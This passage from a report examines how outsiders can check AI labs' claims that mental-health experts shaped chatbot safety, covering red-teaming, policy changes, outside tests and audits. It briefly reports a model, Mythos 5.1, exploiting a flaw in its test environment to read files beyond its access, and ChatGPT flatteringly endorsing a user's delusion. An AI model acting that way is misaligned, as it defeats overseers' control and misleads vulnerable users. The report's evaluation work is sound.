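| Outsiders repeat those tests or run them instead | 50% for Anthropic, 25% for OpenAI and Amazon, 0–10% for the rest |
| Internal or external red teams search for unknown risks | 0–10% for all |
| Outside testers can write their reports without interference | 0% for all |

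Labs earned little credit for simply mentioning experts. Anthropic's promise to seek outside input on its assessments scored 10 percent on the criterion for verifying safeguards. G42, an Emirati company whose framework SaferAI helped to write, got 25 percent on the same criterion, although it promised outside advice only when it considered this appropriate. To score well on the search for unknown risks, a lab would have to say what expertise the work requires, why its team is qualified, and how much time and access the team gets.

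The assessment covers written commitments, not what labs do. Anthropic, for example, had described open-ended red-teaming in a 2022 paper, but got no credit for it because its framework didn't mention it. Anthropic also replaced its framework in February 2026, so its scores are out of date. These frameworks concern catastrophes such as biological attacks, so they are almost no help in judging whether a lab tests mental health responses well. The zeros for non-interference are still striking, because a lab could easily promise not to interfere unless it wanted to keep that option.

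### Is red-teaming for show?

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, warn that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater", though they accept that companies may use it effectively in private. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, go further, arguing that red-teaming has helped make safety claims acceptable to the public and to regulators even though it can't support the guarantees people want. No team can test every use of a general-purpose model, and repeating the exercise with similar people may leave the same gaps. Spelda and Stritecky also note the lack of standards for what red-team reports disclose and how labs check their fixes.

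In its entry in OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI gives the example of GPT-4o, which was red-teamed by more than 100 outside testers who together spoke 45 languages and came from 29 countries. The testers had access to versions from different stages of training over several months. This is more useful to know than the number of testers or their backgrounds, because failures found early could still affect the model. But OpenAI doesn't name any failure or fix in the example, and refers readers to the system card for details.

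The best reply to skepticism about red-teaming is that it finds things that fixed tests miss. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which draws on work at Microsoft, grants that some skepticism is healthy but argues that red teams go beyond standard tests of a model by imitating real attacks on a whole product. A product may have a weakness in how its parts fit together, which a test of the model alone would never find. During outside testing of Mythos 5.1, one of Anthropic's partners saw the model exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it wasn't supposed to reach. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity, but a test that only scored the model's answers could easily have missed it.

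Fixed tests also become less useful as models improve. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the September card, says that Anthropic's tests for its higher risk thresholds have become "largely vibe checks", partly because models keep getting top scores on the formal ones. The lab's argument then depends more on expert judgment, just as that judgment becomes harder for outsiders to check.

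Skilled probing can be very efficient. Kaur gives illustrative figures for a team that breaks 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. If that team finds no failures in a campaign, the result is as strong evidence of safety as about 4,400 prompts without a failure on a fixed test for a rare harm. A lab that wants credit for having such a team could publish how often the team broke earlier models and how many of those failures came back after the fix.

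## Finding out whether expert advice changed anything

Expert advice influenced a model if it led the lab to do something it wouldn't otherwise have done. Outsiders find this harder to check than any other part of a claim, because they would need to know what the lab would have done without the advice. A lab can agree with everything its experts say without being influenced by them, if it had already planned to do what they recommend.

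Influence still leaves traces. Roughly from weakest to strongest, they are:

1. a general statement of thanks, or a credit such as "informed by"
2. a particular decision that the lab attributes to experts
3. a dated change in a published policy on the model's behavior
4. a log of what the experts recommended, with the lab's answers and reasons
5. a comparison of models trained with and without the experts' data.

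### Credits and attributed decisions

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets adult users nominate someone for OpenAI to alert if the user seems at serious risk of self-harm. OpenAI says the feature was "informed by" its physician network and its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI. The alert mentions self-harm but includes no transcript, and a trained person reviews the case before the alert goes out. A clinician could well have insisted on these details, but OpenAI doesn't attribute any of them to an expert. It quotes a council member, Munmun De Choudhury of Georgia Tech, approving of the feature, but her approval doesn't show that expert advice changed it.

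OpenAI was more specific about parental controls, saying it had consulted individual council members on which controls to build first and how to notify parents of a teenager in distress. Someone with OpenAI's earlier plans could check whether the order changed after those conversations.

### Changes to the Model Spec

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI dates each version, so anyone can compare two versions to see what changed, but OpenAI doesn't always explain why. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), about the February 2025 version, opens by crediting "external feedback", which could have come from experts or from ordinary users.

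The version that OpenAI (2025) dated October 27 came out on the same day as the announcement about 170 mental health experts. Under its section "Respect real-world ties", the assistant may not start flirting or enter into any relationship that undermines a user's desire for human contact. If a user mentions feeling lonely, the assistant should offer to talk but shouldn't say it wishes it could hold them. This is a "root" rule, which neither app developers nor users can override, though they can override OpenAI's broader guidance on mental health conversations because it is only a default. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, quoted in *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts*, described the section on real-world ties as new and said the self-harm section now also covered signs of delusions and mania.

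These are specific, public changes on the subject the experts were working on, but they are weaker evidence of influence than they look. OpenAI said it updated the document to make "longstanding goals more explicit". If so, the company already had these goals, and the experts may at most have helped with the wording. The Model Spec sometimes explains where a principle came from, as it does for its section on objectivity, but its section on real-world ties doesn't credit anyone.

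A chart caption in the October announcement labels the new model "gpt-5-oct-3", so the model probably existed about three weeks before this version of the Model Spec. OpenAI's more detailed taxonomies probably shaped the model more than the Model Spec did. The date on the Model Spec shows when OpenAI published a rule, not when it adopted the rule or who suggested it.

The text itself can offer clues about whether experts shaped it. In its model answer to a suicidal user in the United States, OpenAI calls the 988 service the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline, a name the service dropped in 2022. Someone who worked in suicide prevention would probably have corrected that, so a specialist probably didn't edit this answer closely. But OpenAI also tells the assistant never to change the subject or quit when a user is discussing their mental health. That reads more like a clinician's advice,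 since a cautious company might prefer to end such a conversation. An outsider could find the version in which that rule first appeared and ask OpenAI whom it consulted in the months before.

If the Model Spec doesn't change after OpenAI consults experts, that is only weak evidence that OpenAI ignored their advice, because the company says the public version may leave out details of its policies.

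### Keeping a log of advice

When outsiders reviewed its gpt-oss tests, OpenAI recorded which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the rest. It could do the same for clinicians' advice on training. An entry might show that a psychiatrist wanted the model to ask about immediate danger before offering a hotline, that OpenAI agreed except where the user had already answered, and when the new rule took effect.

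The log should also include the lab's own plan, written down before the experts saw it. Otherwise, the lab can list many things it was already going to do as "accepted" advice.

Counting accepted recommendations can also mislead. A lab that accepts 19 out of 20 can report a 95 percent acceptance rate, even if the one it refused was a recommendation not to release the model.

### Training with and without the experts' data

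The most direct way to measure the effect of expert-written replies is to train two versions of a model, one with those replies and one without, and keep everything else the same. In October 2025, OpenAI instead compared a new model with older ones, and that comparison can't separate the experts' contribution from everything else that changed.

Suppose an old model fails in 20 percent of hard conversations and the new one fails in 8 percent, a drop of 12 percentage points. If a version of the new model trained without the clinicians' replies failed in 12 percent, those replies would account for only four points of the drop. If that version also failed in 8 percent, they would account for none of it.

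The system card that OpenAI published with the October announcement allows a very crude check of this kind. Judging by the scores, failures on sexual and exploitative content, where psychiatrists probably had little input, fell by 58 percent. That is more than on either self-harm test, where clinicians were involved, but much less than on mental health and emotional reliance. The tests differ in difficulty, and OpenAI had worked on self-harm for longer, so this doesn't show that clinicians failed to help there. But something other than psychiatrists' advice evidently improved the model's scores during the same period, and it may account for part of the gains in the other areas.

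A proper comparison needs a second version of the model trained on other replies to the same prompts, which careful writers with no clinical training could supply. If the clinicians' replies were removed and not replaced, the comparison might show only that more training data helps. Clinicians who had no part in the training would rate both versions' responses without knowing which version produced each one. An automated grader based on the original experts' taxonomy would be a poor substitute, because it would probably favor the version trained on those experts' replies.

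A lab could feasibly collect enough ratings. If one version of the model failed 20 percent of the time and the other 15 percent, the lab would need about 900 independent responses from each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. The total of 1,800 is about as many as OpenAI's clinicians reviewed for the October announcement. The lab would also have to train each version several times, since two models trained on the same data can differ by chance.

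This would still miss some of the experts' influence, because if a psychiatrist had also improved the taxonomy, both versions would benefit. The lab could measure that effect separately by training another version with the taxonomy from before the psychiatrist's review. Meta would be a good candidate for such a test because it says over 1,000 physicians helped curate its training data.

### The Expert Council and adult mode

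OpenAI announced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on October 14, 2025, with eight members, mostly researchers on technology, mental health and child development. They were to advise the company, pose questions and help define healthy interactions with AI. OpenAI added, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make". It was working with a separate group of clinicians from its physician network to shape the model's behavior. The council first met in the week before the announcement. That was after the date in the October model's name, so the council as a body can't have shaped that model, although OpenAI had informally consulted many of its members earlier in the year.

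ICT&health's *OpenAI establishes welfare council for ChatGPT* (2025) relayed a complaint from Ars Technica that the council had no specialist in suicide prevention, although more than forty experts had called for that kind of expertise a month earlier. OpenAI's physician network did include people who worked in crisis intervention, which is a reasonable answer about training. It is a weaker answer about the council, because OpenAI planned to ask its members how AI should behave in sensitive situations.

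A later copy of OpenAI's announcement lists six members, two fewer than before, and doesn't explain the change. Two people may have left, or there may be a more mundane reason. Saving a council's membership list and asking about any changes is worthwhile because a resignation can be a sign that the lab ignored its advisers.

Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults. He hadn't warned his staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal investigation. When OpenAI briefed the council on this "adult mode" in January 2026, the members unanimously opposed it. They argued that AI-generated erotica could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would get around the age checks. One member pointed to users who had died by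 suicide after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, and warned that OpenAI could create a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told the council it planned to go ahead.

The worry about minors was well founded, because OpenAI's age-prediction system at one point mistook minors for adults about 12 percent of the time. That error rate could have let in up to 12 million of the company's roughly 100 million weekly underage users. OpenAI replied that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system is foolproof, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*.

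OpenAI planned to launch adult mode in December 2025, then in the first quarter of 2026. In early March it postponed the launch again without setting a new date, and later that month the Financial Times reported that the project was on hold indefinitely. OpenAI told the newspaper it would first do "long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachments", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that people inside the company had also discussed dropping the project altogether.

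ChatGPT's adult mode still had no launch date in September 2026, and the existing limits on erotic content still applied, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). OpenAI has therefore neither launched the mode nor publicly ruled it out.

### Did the council make a difference?

Up to early March, the council seems to have advised OpenAI without any authority over its decisions. OpenAI told the council about a plan it already meant to carry out, and kept working on it after every member had objected. The first delay can't have been a response to the January briefing, because the December launch date had already passed. OpenAI said it delayed the launch in March because its engineers had higher priorities, including changes to ChatGPT's intelligence and personality. It added that it still believed in "treating adults like adults", according to TechRadar's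 *ChatGPT has delayed the roll out of its adult mode again*.

The indefinite hold is harder to interpret. OpenAI showed its advisers a product before launch, they objected, and the product hasn't come out. OpenAI says it needs to do more research on the effects of emotional attachments, a concern close to the council's first objection.

But OpenAI had other reasons to shelve the feature. The Next Web reports that models trained on sexual material also produced illegal scenarios that engineers struggled to filter out. Some employees doubted that the feature fitted OpenAI's mission, and some investors thought it risked the company's reputation for little gain. OpenAI also faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, which gave it its own reason to worry about attachment. Its Model Spec had warned against unhealthy relationships with the assistant since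 October. OpenAI might well have shelved the feature even if the council had never met.

The council's objections may have had more effect once they became public. The Journal reported them in March, shortly before the Financial Times reported the hold, and the publicity could have worried investors or strengthened the position of staff who had doubts. The council could also have changed the feature without stopping it. OpenAI planned to allow erotic text but no erotic images, voice or video, and it hasn't said whether the council influenced that decision.

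The council was probably one pressure among several, and there is little sign that its opposition would have been enough by itself.

### What documents would settle it

In its May 2026 post on safety summaries, which are ChatGPT's notes on earlier warning signs, OpenAI says clinicians informed decisions including when to create a summary and how long to take it into account. It doesn't say what they advised, whereas with adult mode outsiders know what the experts advised but not whether it mattered. OpenAI also doesn't give the time limit it chose, saying only that it keeps the summaries "for a limited time", which could mean a week or a year. If a psychiatrist told a reporter that she had recommended 30 days, the reporter couldn't tell whether OpenAI had followed her advice.

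The clinicians were also advising OpenAI on how to build something it wanted to build, while the council objected to building something at all. Companies find the first kind of advice much easier to accept and more pleasant to write about, so the examples a lab publishes will tend to make its experts look more influential than they are. Outsiders can usefully ask any lab whether experts have ever stopped or delayed something it wanted to release.

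The documents below would answer most of what remains open in the two cases.

| What an outsider needs to know | Adult mode | Safety summaries |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's plan before the advice | The launch plan from before the January briefing | Draft rules on creating and using summaries |
| The advice | Minutes of the briefing and any written objections | The clinicians' dated comments on the draft |
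| What changed afterward | Revised plans from February and March | The final rules, including the time limit |
| Why it changed | The internal memo on the decision to put the project on hold | OpenAI's reason for accepting or refusing each comment |
| Whether the change helped | Results of the promised research | Test results under the draft rules and the final ones |

The memo on the hold would be the most valuable of these, provided someone wrote it at the time, not after the press coverage. If the writer gave the council's objections as a reason and said what OpenAI would have done without them, the memo would be good evidence of influence. If the writer discussed only investors and age checks, the case that the council influenced the decision would be weak.

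OpenAI could publish some of this without revealing anything about the product. It could say who is doing the research on emotional attachment, whether the council will see the results, and what findings would lead it to abandon adult mode.

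## Testing the model's behavior from outside

Outsiders don't need the lab's help to test whether a model behaves as the lab's claim implies. Anyone can type what a person in trouble might type into a chatbot and ask a clinician to judge the reply. But this can't establish whether experts shaped the training, because a model might reply well without their input or badly despite it.

A sound test has seven steps:

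1. Write down the claim, the model version and the date.
2. Test the product that people use, on its default settings.
3. Include long conversations as well as single messages.
4. Run each prompt more than once.
5. Have qualified people rate the replies without knowing which version wrote them.
6. Add control prompts, which resemble the risky ones but contain no sign of risk.
7. Compare replies from before the change with replies from after it.

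### Setting up the test

The claim has to be specific enough that a test could show it is false, such as "The October 3 model gives fewer undesired replies to signs of psychosis than the August 15 model." A claim like "ChatGPT now handles distress better" is too vague, because almost any result would be consistent with it.

Many evaluators send prompts through an API, the connection software developers use, because it is quick and easy to automate. But the API can leave out parts of the consumer app, such as a crisis banner. Transluce got special access from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to study how the API and the app differ. Outsiders without that access can still type prompts into the app by hand. They should include the free version, since OpenAI has reported about 900 million ChatGPT users and 50 million subscribers, which means that testing only the paid product covers about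 6 percent of users.

A short test can underestimate the danger of some models and miss that others become safer as the conversation goes on, according to *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026). The study tested how chatbots respond to a user who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. According to 404 Media, the researchers compared replies to the first message, after 50 turns, and after all 116. GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini came out as the riskiest, and the newer GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did better.

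Repeat runs matter because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. PsyPost describes a study in which researchers put 30 questions about suicide to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times each, producing 9,000 responses. Thirteen clinicians had rated how risky a direct answer to each question would be. A hundred runs give a very good measure of how consistently a chatbot answers one question, but the study still covers only 30 questions.

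Control prompts show whether a model has become cautious about everything. A chatbot that answered every message with a hotline number would always refer suicidal users to help, but it would be useless to someone asking about a sad film.

Comparing a model's replies before and after an update is the hardest step to arrange once the update is out, because labs withdraw old models. An outsider who expects an update should save replies from the current model, then mix them with replies from the new one and give the whole set to the same raters. Ratings made months apart by different people are much harder to compare.

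If the lab has disclosed what its experts recommended, outsiders can use the same comparison to check whether the model's behavior changed in those ways. If it did, that is weak evidence that the experts influenced the training.

### How many responses are enough?

Suppose a lab says that failures have fallen from 20 percent to 10 percent. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5 percent significance level, the number of responses needed from each version is roughly:

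n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.20 and p₂ = 0.10, this gives 7.85 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 200 from each version. A tester who collects only 50 from each would detect the improvement about 30 percent of the time and could easily report that nothing had changed.

The number depends heavily on how common failures are, even if they always fall by half:

| Failure rate before | Failure rate after | Independent responses needed per version |
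|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 55 |
| 20% | 10% | 200 |
| 10% | 5% | 430 |
| 2% | 1% | 2,300 |

This is a good reason to use hard prompts, as long as nobody mistakes the result for the failure rate in ordinary use. OpenAI's automated scores in October 2025 implied that the failure rate on its hard mental health cases had fallen from 73 to 8 percent. Outsiders could have confirmed a change that large with a few dozen responses from each model, if they had been able to get the prompts.

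As in red-teaming, reusing prompts raises the number of responses needed. If replies to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3 and the tester runs each prompt ten times, the test needs about 740 responses per version, from 74 prompts. Running each prompt twice lowers the total to about 260, from 130 prompts. Writing more prompts is therefore usually better than rerunning the same ones many times. Giving both versions the same prompts recovers some of the lost precision, because a hard prompt is hard for both.

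Mistakes by raters also raise the number of responses needed. If raters miss a fifth of the bad replies and wrongly mark down a tenth of the good ones, true failure rates of 20 and 10 percent will appear as 24 and 17 percent. Detecting that smaller gap takes about 520 responses per version.

A regulator or a hospital considering the product could still easily afford the basic test. Two clinicians who each reviewed 400 replies at five minutes per reply would work about 67 hours in total. At the $130 to $180 an hour that Mercor's listing offered physicians, their work would cost roughly $9,000 to $12,000.

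### ChatGPT and psychotic prompts

Shen, Hamati and colleagues (2026) followed several of these steps in *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, a research letter in *JAMA Psychiatry*. They wrote 79 messages that a person with psychosis might send and matched each with a control message of similar length and wording but without psychotic content. They sent all 158 messages once to each of three versions of ChatGPT: the free product, GPT-4o, and GPT-5 Auto, which was then the default for paying users. Two clinicians rated the 474 responses as completely appropriate, somewhat appropriate or completely inappropriate.

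Gratzer, who writes a weekly digest of psychiatry papers, quotes an exchange in which a user told ChatGPT that a "cosmic council" had appointed them to guide humanity and asked what their priorities should be. ChatGPT called this "an incredible—and profound—calling" and offered seven priorities.

News reports of the results give different numbers because the letter contains two analyses. In the main analysis, which covered all three versions together, psychotic prompts had 25.84 times the odds of a less appropriate rating with the free product and 8.53 times with GPT-5 Auto. Analyzing each version separately gave odds ratios of 43.37 for the free product, 14.15 for GPT-4o and 9.08 for GPT-5 Auto. Psychiatric News Alert's *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026) reported the 43-fold and ninefold figures, while Dolan's *ChatGPT’s free version is 26 times more likely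 to respond inappropriately* (2026) used the main analysis.

These estimates are imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval for the free product runs from about 12 to 54 in the main analysis and from 18 to 113 in the separate one. Clinicians rated most control responses as completely appropriate, so a few poor ones could change the ratio a lot.

The "26 times more likely" in Dolan's headline is also a misreading of an odds ratio, 25.84, though the researchers used similar wording in their preprint. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose 5 percent of control responses got a less than perfect rating, which is odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying those odds by 25.84 gives a rate of about 58 percent for psychotic prompts, which is roughly 12 times the control rate and still very bad. The "less appropriate" ratings also include responses that the clinicians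 considered somewhat appropriate.

The clinicians were blind to which version had written each response, but they could see the prompts and tell the psychotic messages, such as one about a cosmic council, from the neutral ones. If they expected worse responses to psychotic messages, that could have inflated the odds ratios. The scoring rule worked in the other direction. According to their data page, Shen and colleagues took the midpoint of the two clinicians' ratings and rounded down, so a response rated completely appropriate by one and somewhat appropriate by the other counted as completely appropriate.

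Amandeep Jutla, one of the researchers, told Dolan that GPT-4o and GPT-5 had statistically "the same greatly elevated rate" of inappropriate responses. The researchers found no clear difference between the two, but their study was too small to establish that the rates were the same. With 79 psychotic prompts per version, it would probably miss a fall in failures from 20 to 10 percent about half the time.

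Shen and colleagues tested GPT-5 on August 28 and 29, 2025, before OpenAI's improved model of October 3. Their results therefore can't show whether the October update worked, even though the study came out in March 2026, five months after OpenAI announced the update. If anything, the study supports part of OpenAI's account, because the GPT-5 they tested was probably close to the August 15 version that OpenAI used as its baseline, and OpenAI's own tests also found that this version did badly on psychosis and mania.

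The study could still become the first half of a before-and-after test. Someone could send the same 158 prompts to a current model, mix the new responses with those saved from August, and have clinicians rate them all. The researchers have published the ratings but not the prompts or responses, which they share on reasonable request.

A repeat could also rate responses in more detail. The researchers plan to assess separately whether a response recognizes the problem, avoids reinforcing the delusion, conveys urgency and offers resources. A single score can't distinguish a chatbot that encourages a delusion from one that handles it gently but doesn't suggest a doctor, and a lab would need to fix those faults in different ways.

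### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

The best-known outside test of an OpenAI health product is reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, which Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. The researchers began testing ChatGPT Health two days after its launch. They wrote 30 medical scenarios, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as lab results. They varied the patient's race and sex, whether a friend had played down or exaggerated the problem, and whether something like a lack of insurance made care harder to get. This gave 60 vignettes in 16 variants each, or 960 responses.

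For each vignette, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four answers:

- A: monitor at home
- B: see a doctor in the next few weeks
- C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours
- D: go to the emergency room now.

Three physicians set the correct answers using clinical guidelines. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52 percent), ChatGPT Health chose C instead of the correct answer, D. It also recommended more care than necessary in 65 percent of responses to cases that people could safely monitor at home.

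The 64 responses came from only four vignettes, which covered a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a supplementary test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, ChatGPT Health chose the emergency room in all 128 responses. The error rate across both sets is 17 percent, but a different choice of emergencies could have produced almost any figure. One of the study's peer reviewers objected that the variants had little effect on the outcome, so the model "isn't truly being stress tested 960 times".

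The asthma result is still worrying. ChatGPT Health identified a warning sign that the patient wasn't breathing well enough, then gave reasons not to treat it as an emergency, such as his ability to speak in full sentences. It did this in nearly every variant, so the error wasn't just chance in one run. This result shows a serious weakness in one kind of case, but it doesn't show that the product misses half of all emergencies.

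The study also tested a crisis banner that links to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. Ramaswamy and colleagues' supplement gives the number of times it appeared:

| Scenario | With test results | Symptoms and history only |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts, with a method in mind | 0 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Suicidal thoughts after antidepressants failed | 16 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Passive suicidal thoughts in worsening depression | 2 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
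| Four other scenarios with suicidal thoughts | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

In the first scenario, adding normal lab results made the banner disappear, though the results had no bearing on the patient's risk of suicide. The banner was clearly unreliable. Ramaswamy and colleagues also say it appeared more reliably for patients at lower risk, but the evidence for this is weaker. By the supplement's classification, the banner appeared in 17 percent of responses to patients with active suicidal thoughts and a method in mind, and in 24 percent of responses to those without a method. All the responses to patients without a method came from the antidepressant scenario.

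A reply can be good even when the banner is missing. In the first scenario, ChatGPT Health told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours whether or not the banner appeared, and the physicians considered that advice acceptable. The banner is also a feature of the platform, so its failures aren't evidence about clinicians' work on the model's replies.

OpenAI responded that the study didn't reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, which it built for conversations with follow-up questions. It also said only a limited number of users had access and it was still improving the product, according to Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026). OpenAI also said it continuously updates the model, according to Pulse Today.

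The point about conversations is fair, because the researchers' prompt told ChatGPT Health to choose an answer even if it would normally ask a question first. But a longer exchange could also go worse. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji discusses a randomized study in which a model did well by itself but much worse when real people supplied the information. The limited release reduces the number of people an error could reach, but it doesn't make the model less likely to err. Ramaswamy and colleagues have published all their prompts and responses, so OpenAI could rerun the test after each update and publish the results.

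### The reply from Macquarie

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) at Macquarie University in Sydney tested how much the question format had affected the result. They began with 17 scenarios of their own, including a new asthma case, and gave five models the same asthma details 25 times in each of two formats. Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the emergency room when it had to answer with a letter, but recommended it every time when it could answer in its own words. With the same change from letters to free text, GPT-5.2 went from 4 correct answers to 25, and Gemini 3 Flash from 6 to 25. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

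In an earlier version of the paper, the team concluded that the format, not the model's ability, caused the failures. They then ran a more faithful replication on six models with the 60 original vignettes, and the results didn't support such a broad conclusion. They varied the wording (the original or a patient-style rewrite with the same facts) and the form of the answer (a letter or free text).

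| Wording and answer | Acceptable answers, all 60 vignettes | Emergencies rated too low, four vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Original, letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original, free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient-style, letter | 84.4% | 21% |
| Patient-style, free text | 78.7% | 50% |

Free text didn't improve overall accuracy this time, and with patient-style wording it slightly lowered scores. On the four emergency vignettes, it raised the error rate from 21 to 50 percent. The researchers retitled the paper and now present their results as evidence that format affects scores, not that it explains the failures.

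The percentage makes the free-text errors look worse than they were. For ketoacidosis, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones at once, see someone that day, and go to the emergency room if the readings were high or they couldn't check. Two models acting as graders had to convert this advice into a letter, and they often chose C, "within 24–48 hours". The four-letter scale has no option for same-day care between that and "go to the ER now". Adding a fifth option would have been an easy improvement to the original test.

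Fraile Navarro and colleagues show that the 52 percent figure is a poor estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies. They didn't test ChatGPT Health, which wasn't available in their region, so they don't show that it is safe. The models they tested also rated the urgency of the original asthma case too low in most responses, whatever the format, when the case gave only symptoms and history.

The two teams may also disagree about medicine. A physician on the Macquarie team didn't think the emergency room was the only defensible answer for the asthma patient. The three physicians who set the original answers had agreed closely with one another, but all three were authors of the study, and one of them, the lead author, works in urology. The Macquarie objection came from only one physician, who was also an author. Outside testers should have to answer the same questions about their experts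 as labs do. A panel of emergency physicians from outside both teams could review the asthma vignette in an afternoon.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend a test in which the model can ask questions and gets answers written in advance. Neither team has run such a test. It would address OpenAI's objection without the unpredictability of a simulated patient. For example, if the model asked whether an inhaler had helped, every version would get the same reply, and the raters would judge only its final advice.

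### Tests of newer models

Readers can't learn much from either ChatGPT study about the models available at the end of 2026. Transluce's evaluation is more current, covering models released between May 2024 and July 2026. Transluce tested 14 behaviors relevant to mental health and used anonymized information about real conversations, supplied by OpenAI and Anthropic, to make its simulated users more realistic. It found that newer models respond better to obvious crises than older ones, which is more useful than a score for the latest model alone.

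The evaluation's conversations averaged about 20 messages, much longer than a single prompt but far shorter than the 116-turn test of delusions. It also doesn't cover two later models, GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and GPT-6.2, released in November.

Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, got a less encouraging result in October with a test called DistressBench. *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions* (Voss, 2026) reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google recognized users' distress but failed to refer them to help such as a suicide hotline in about 35 percent of test conversations. The figure is a share of conversations, not of chatbots as the title says. The problem was worst in conversations with several turns. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) also describes models that detect distress well but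 often fail to refer users to help.

This doesn't necessarily conflict with Transluce's findings, because a model can respond much better than its predecessor and still leave out a referral. Whether the omission is a failure depends on the conversation. A hotline number is essential for someone in immediate danger but can feel dismissive to someone who is lonely. Before relying on the 35 percent, a reader should find out who decided that each conversation needed a referral, and whether they were clinicians.

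GMJ News' *AI Chatbots Show Persistent Safety Risks in Mental Health Support, Study Finds* (2026) reports on an audit of 810 conversations in which chatbots frequently amplified users' psychological vulnerabilities. The article is from November, but as the *JAMA Psychiatry* letter shows, testing can happen many months before publication. Readers should check which models were tested before applying the result to a current one.

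Outsiders can test a new model the day it comes out by running MentalHealthBench, OpenAI's open benchmark. OpenAI designed it partly because most earlier tests had concentrated on emergencies. But labs can see a public benchmark and may train their models to do well on it, deliberately or not. A tester can check for this by having clinicians write a second set of prompts of similar difficulty and keeping it private. If a new model improves much more on the public set than on the private one, its safety has probably improved less than the public score suggests.

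## What third-party auditors can confirm

A good test can show that a chatbot's replies to people in crisis have improved, but the evidence of who improved them is in contracts, rating logs and training data that only the lab can access. In a third-party audit, an independent body examines such records and publishes its conclusions. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe in *Frontier AI Auditing* how this could work at the leading AI companies. They accept that labs have legitimate reasons to keep many details confidential, but argue that outsiders are right to be skeptical of companies "checking their own homework". Several of the paper's contributors work for organizations that assess AI labs, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have an interest in more audits. Another contributor, Steven Adler, called on OpenAI in 2025 to prove its mental health claims.

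Auditors need inside access most when checking how much work the experts did and how much it influenced training. A psychiatrist knows how many replies she wrote, but only the lab knows how many all the experts wrote and which ones it used in training.

Auditors also need inside access to know which model they are examining. Brundage and colleagues warn that a lab runs many versions at once, so an accurate audit of one version can still give a misleading picture of the company. For example, a lab could show an auditor a model trained on clinicians' replies while most users were talking to a different one.

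### The audit

The lab first has to make a claim that someone could prove wrong. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that AI companies don't make structured claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify. "Worked with more than 170 mental health experts" is also hard to verify or falsify. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes assessments designed to verify or falsify a developer's stated claims, and the same design would work here. An invented example of a checkable claim is "170 licensed clinicians each completed at least one of four listed tasks before October 3, and we trained the model on 4,000 replies written by 60 of them."

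An auditor could then take six steps:

1. Obtain the full roster of experts and their contracts.
2. Check a random sample of their licenses.
3. Match the rating logs to people and dates.
4. Trace the experts' work into the training or evaluation data.
5. Interview experts without the lab present.
6. Rerun the evaluation behind the headline figure.

The auditor should compare the roster with payment records, preferably from the vendor that recruited the experts. These would show whether the lab counted people who signed up but never started. The contracts would show whether raters could decline work outside their field.

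A license check should cover the expert's name and specialty and the date of the work. Some countries may have no register that an auditor can search. The auditor should report those cases separately and not count them as passes.

Each entry in the rating logs should identify a person, a time and a model version. Auditors can use the timestamps to estimate roughly how many hours the experts worked and to spot implausible work, such as 400 supposedly careful ratings in one hour. They can also check whether the experts rated a model before or after the lab finished training it.

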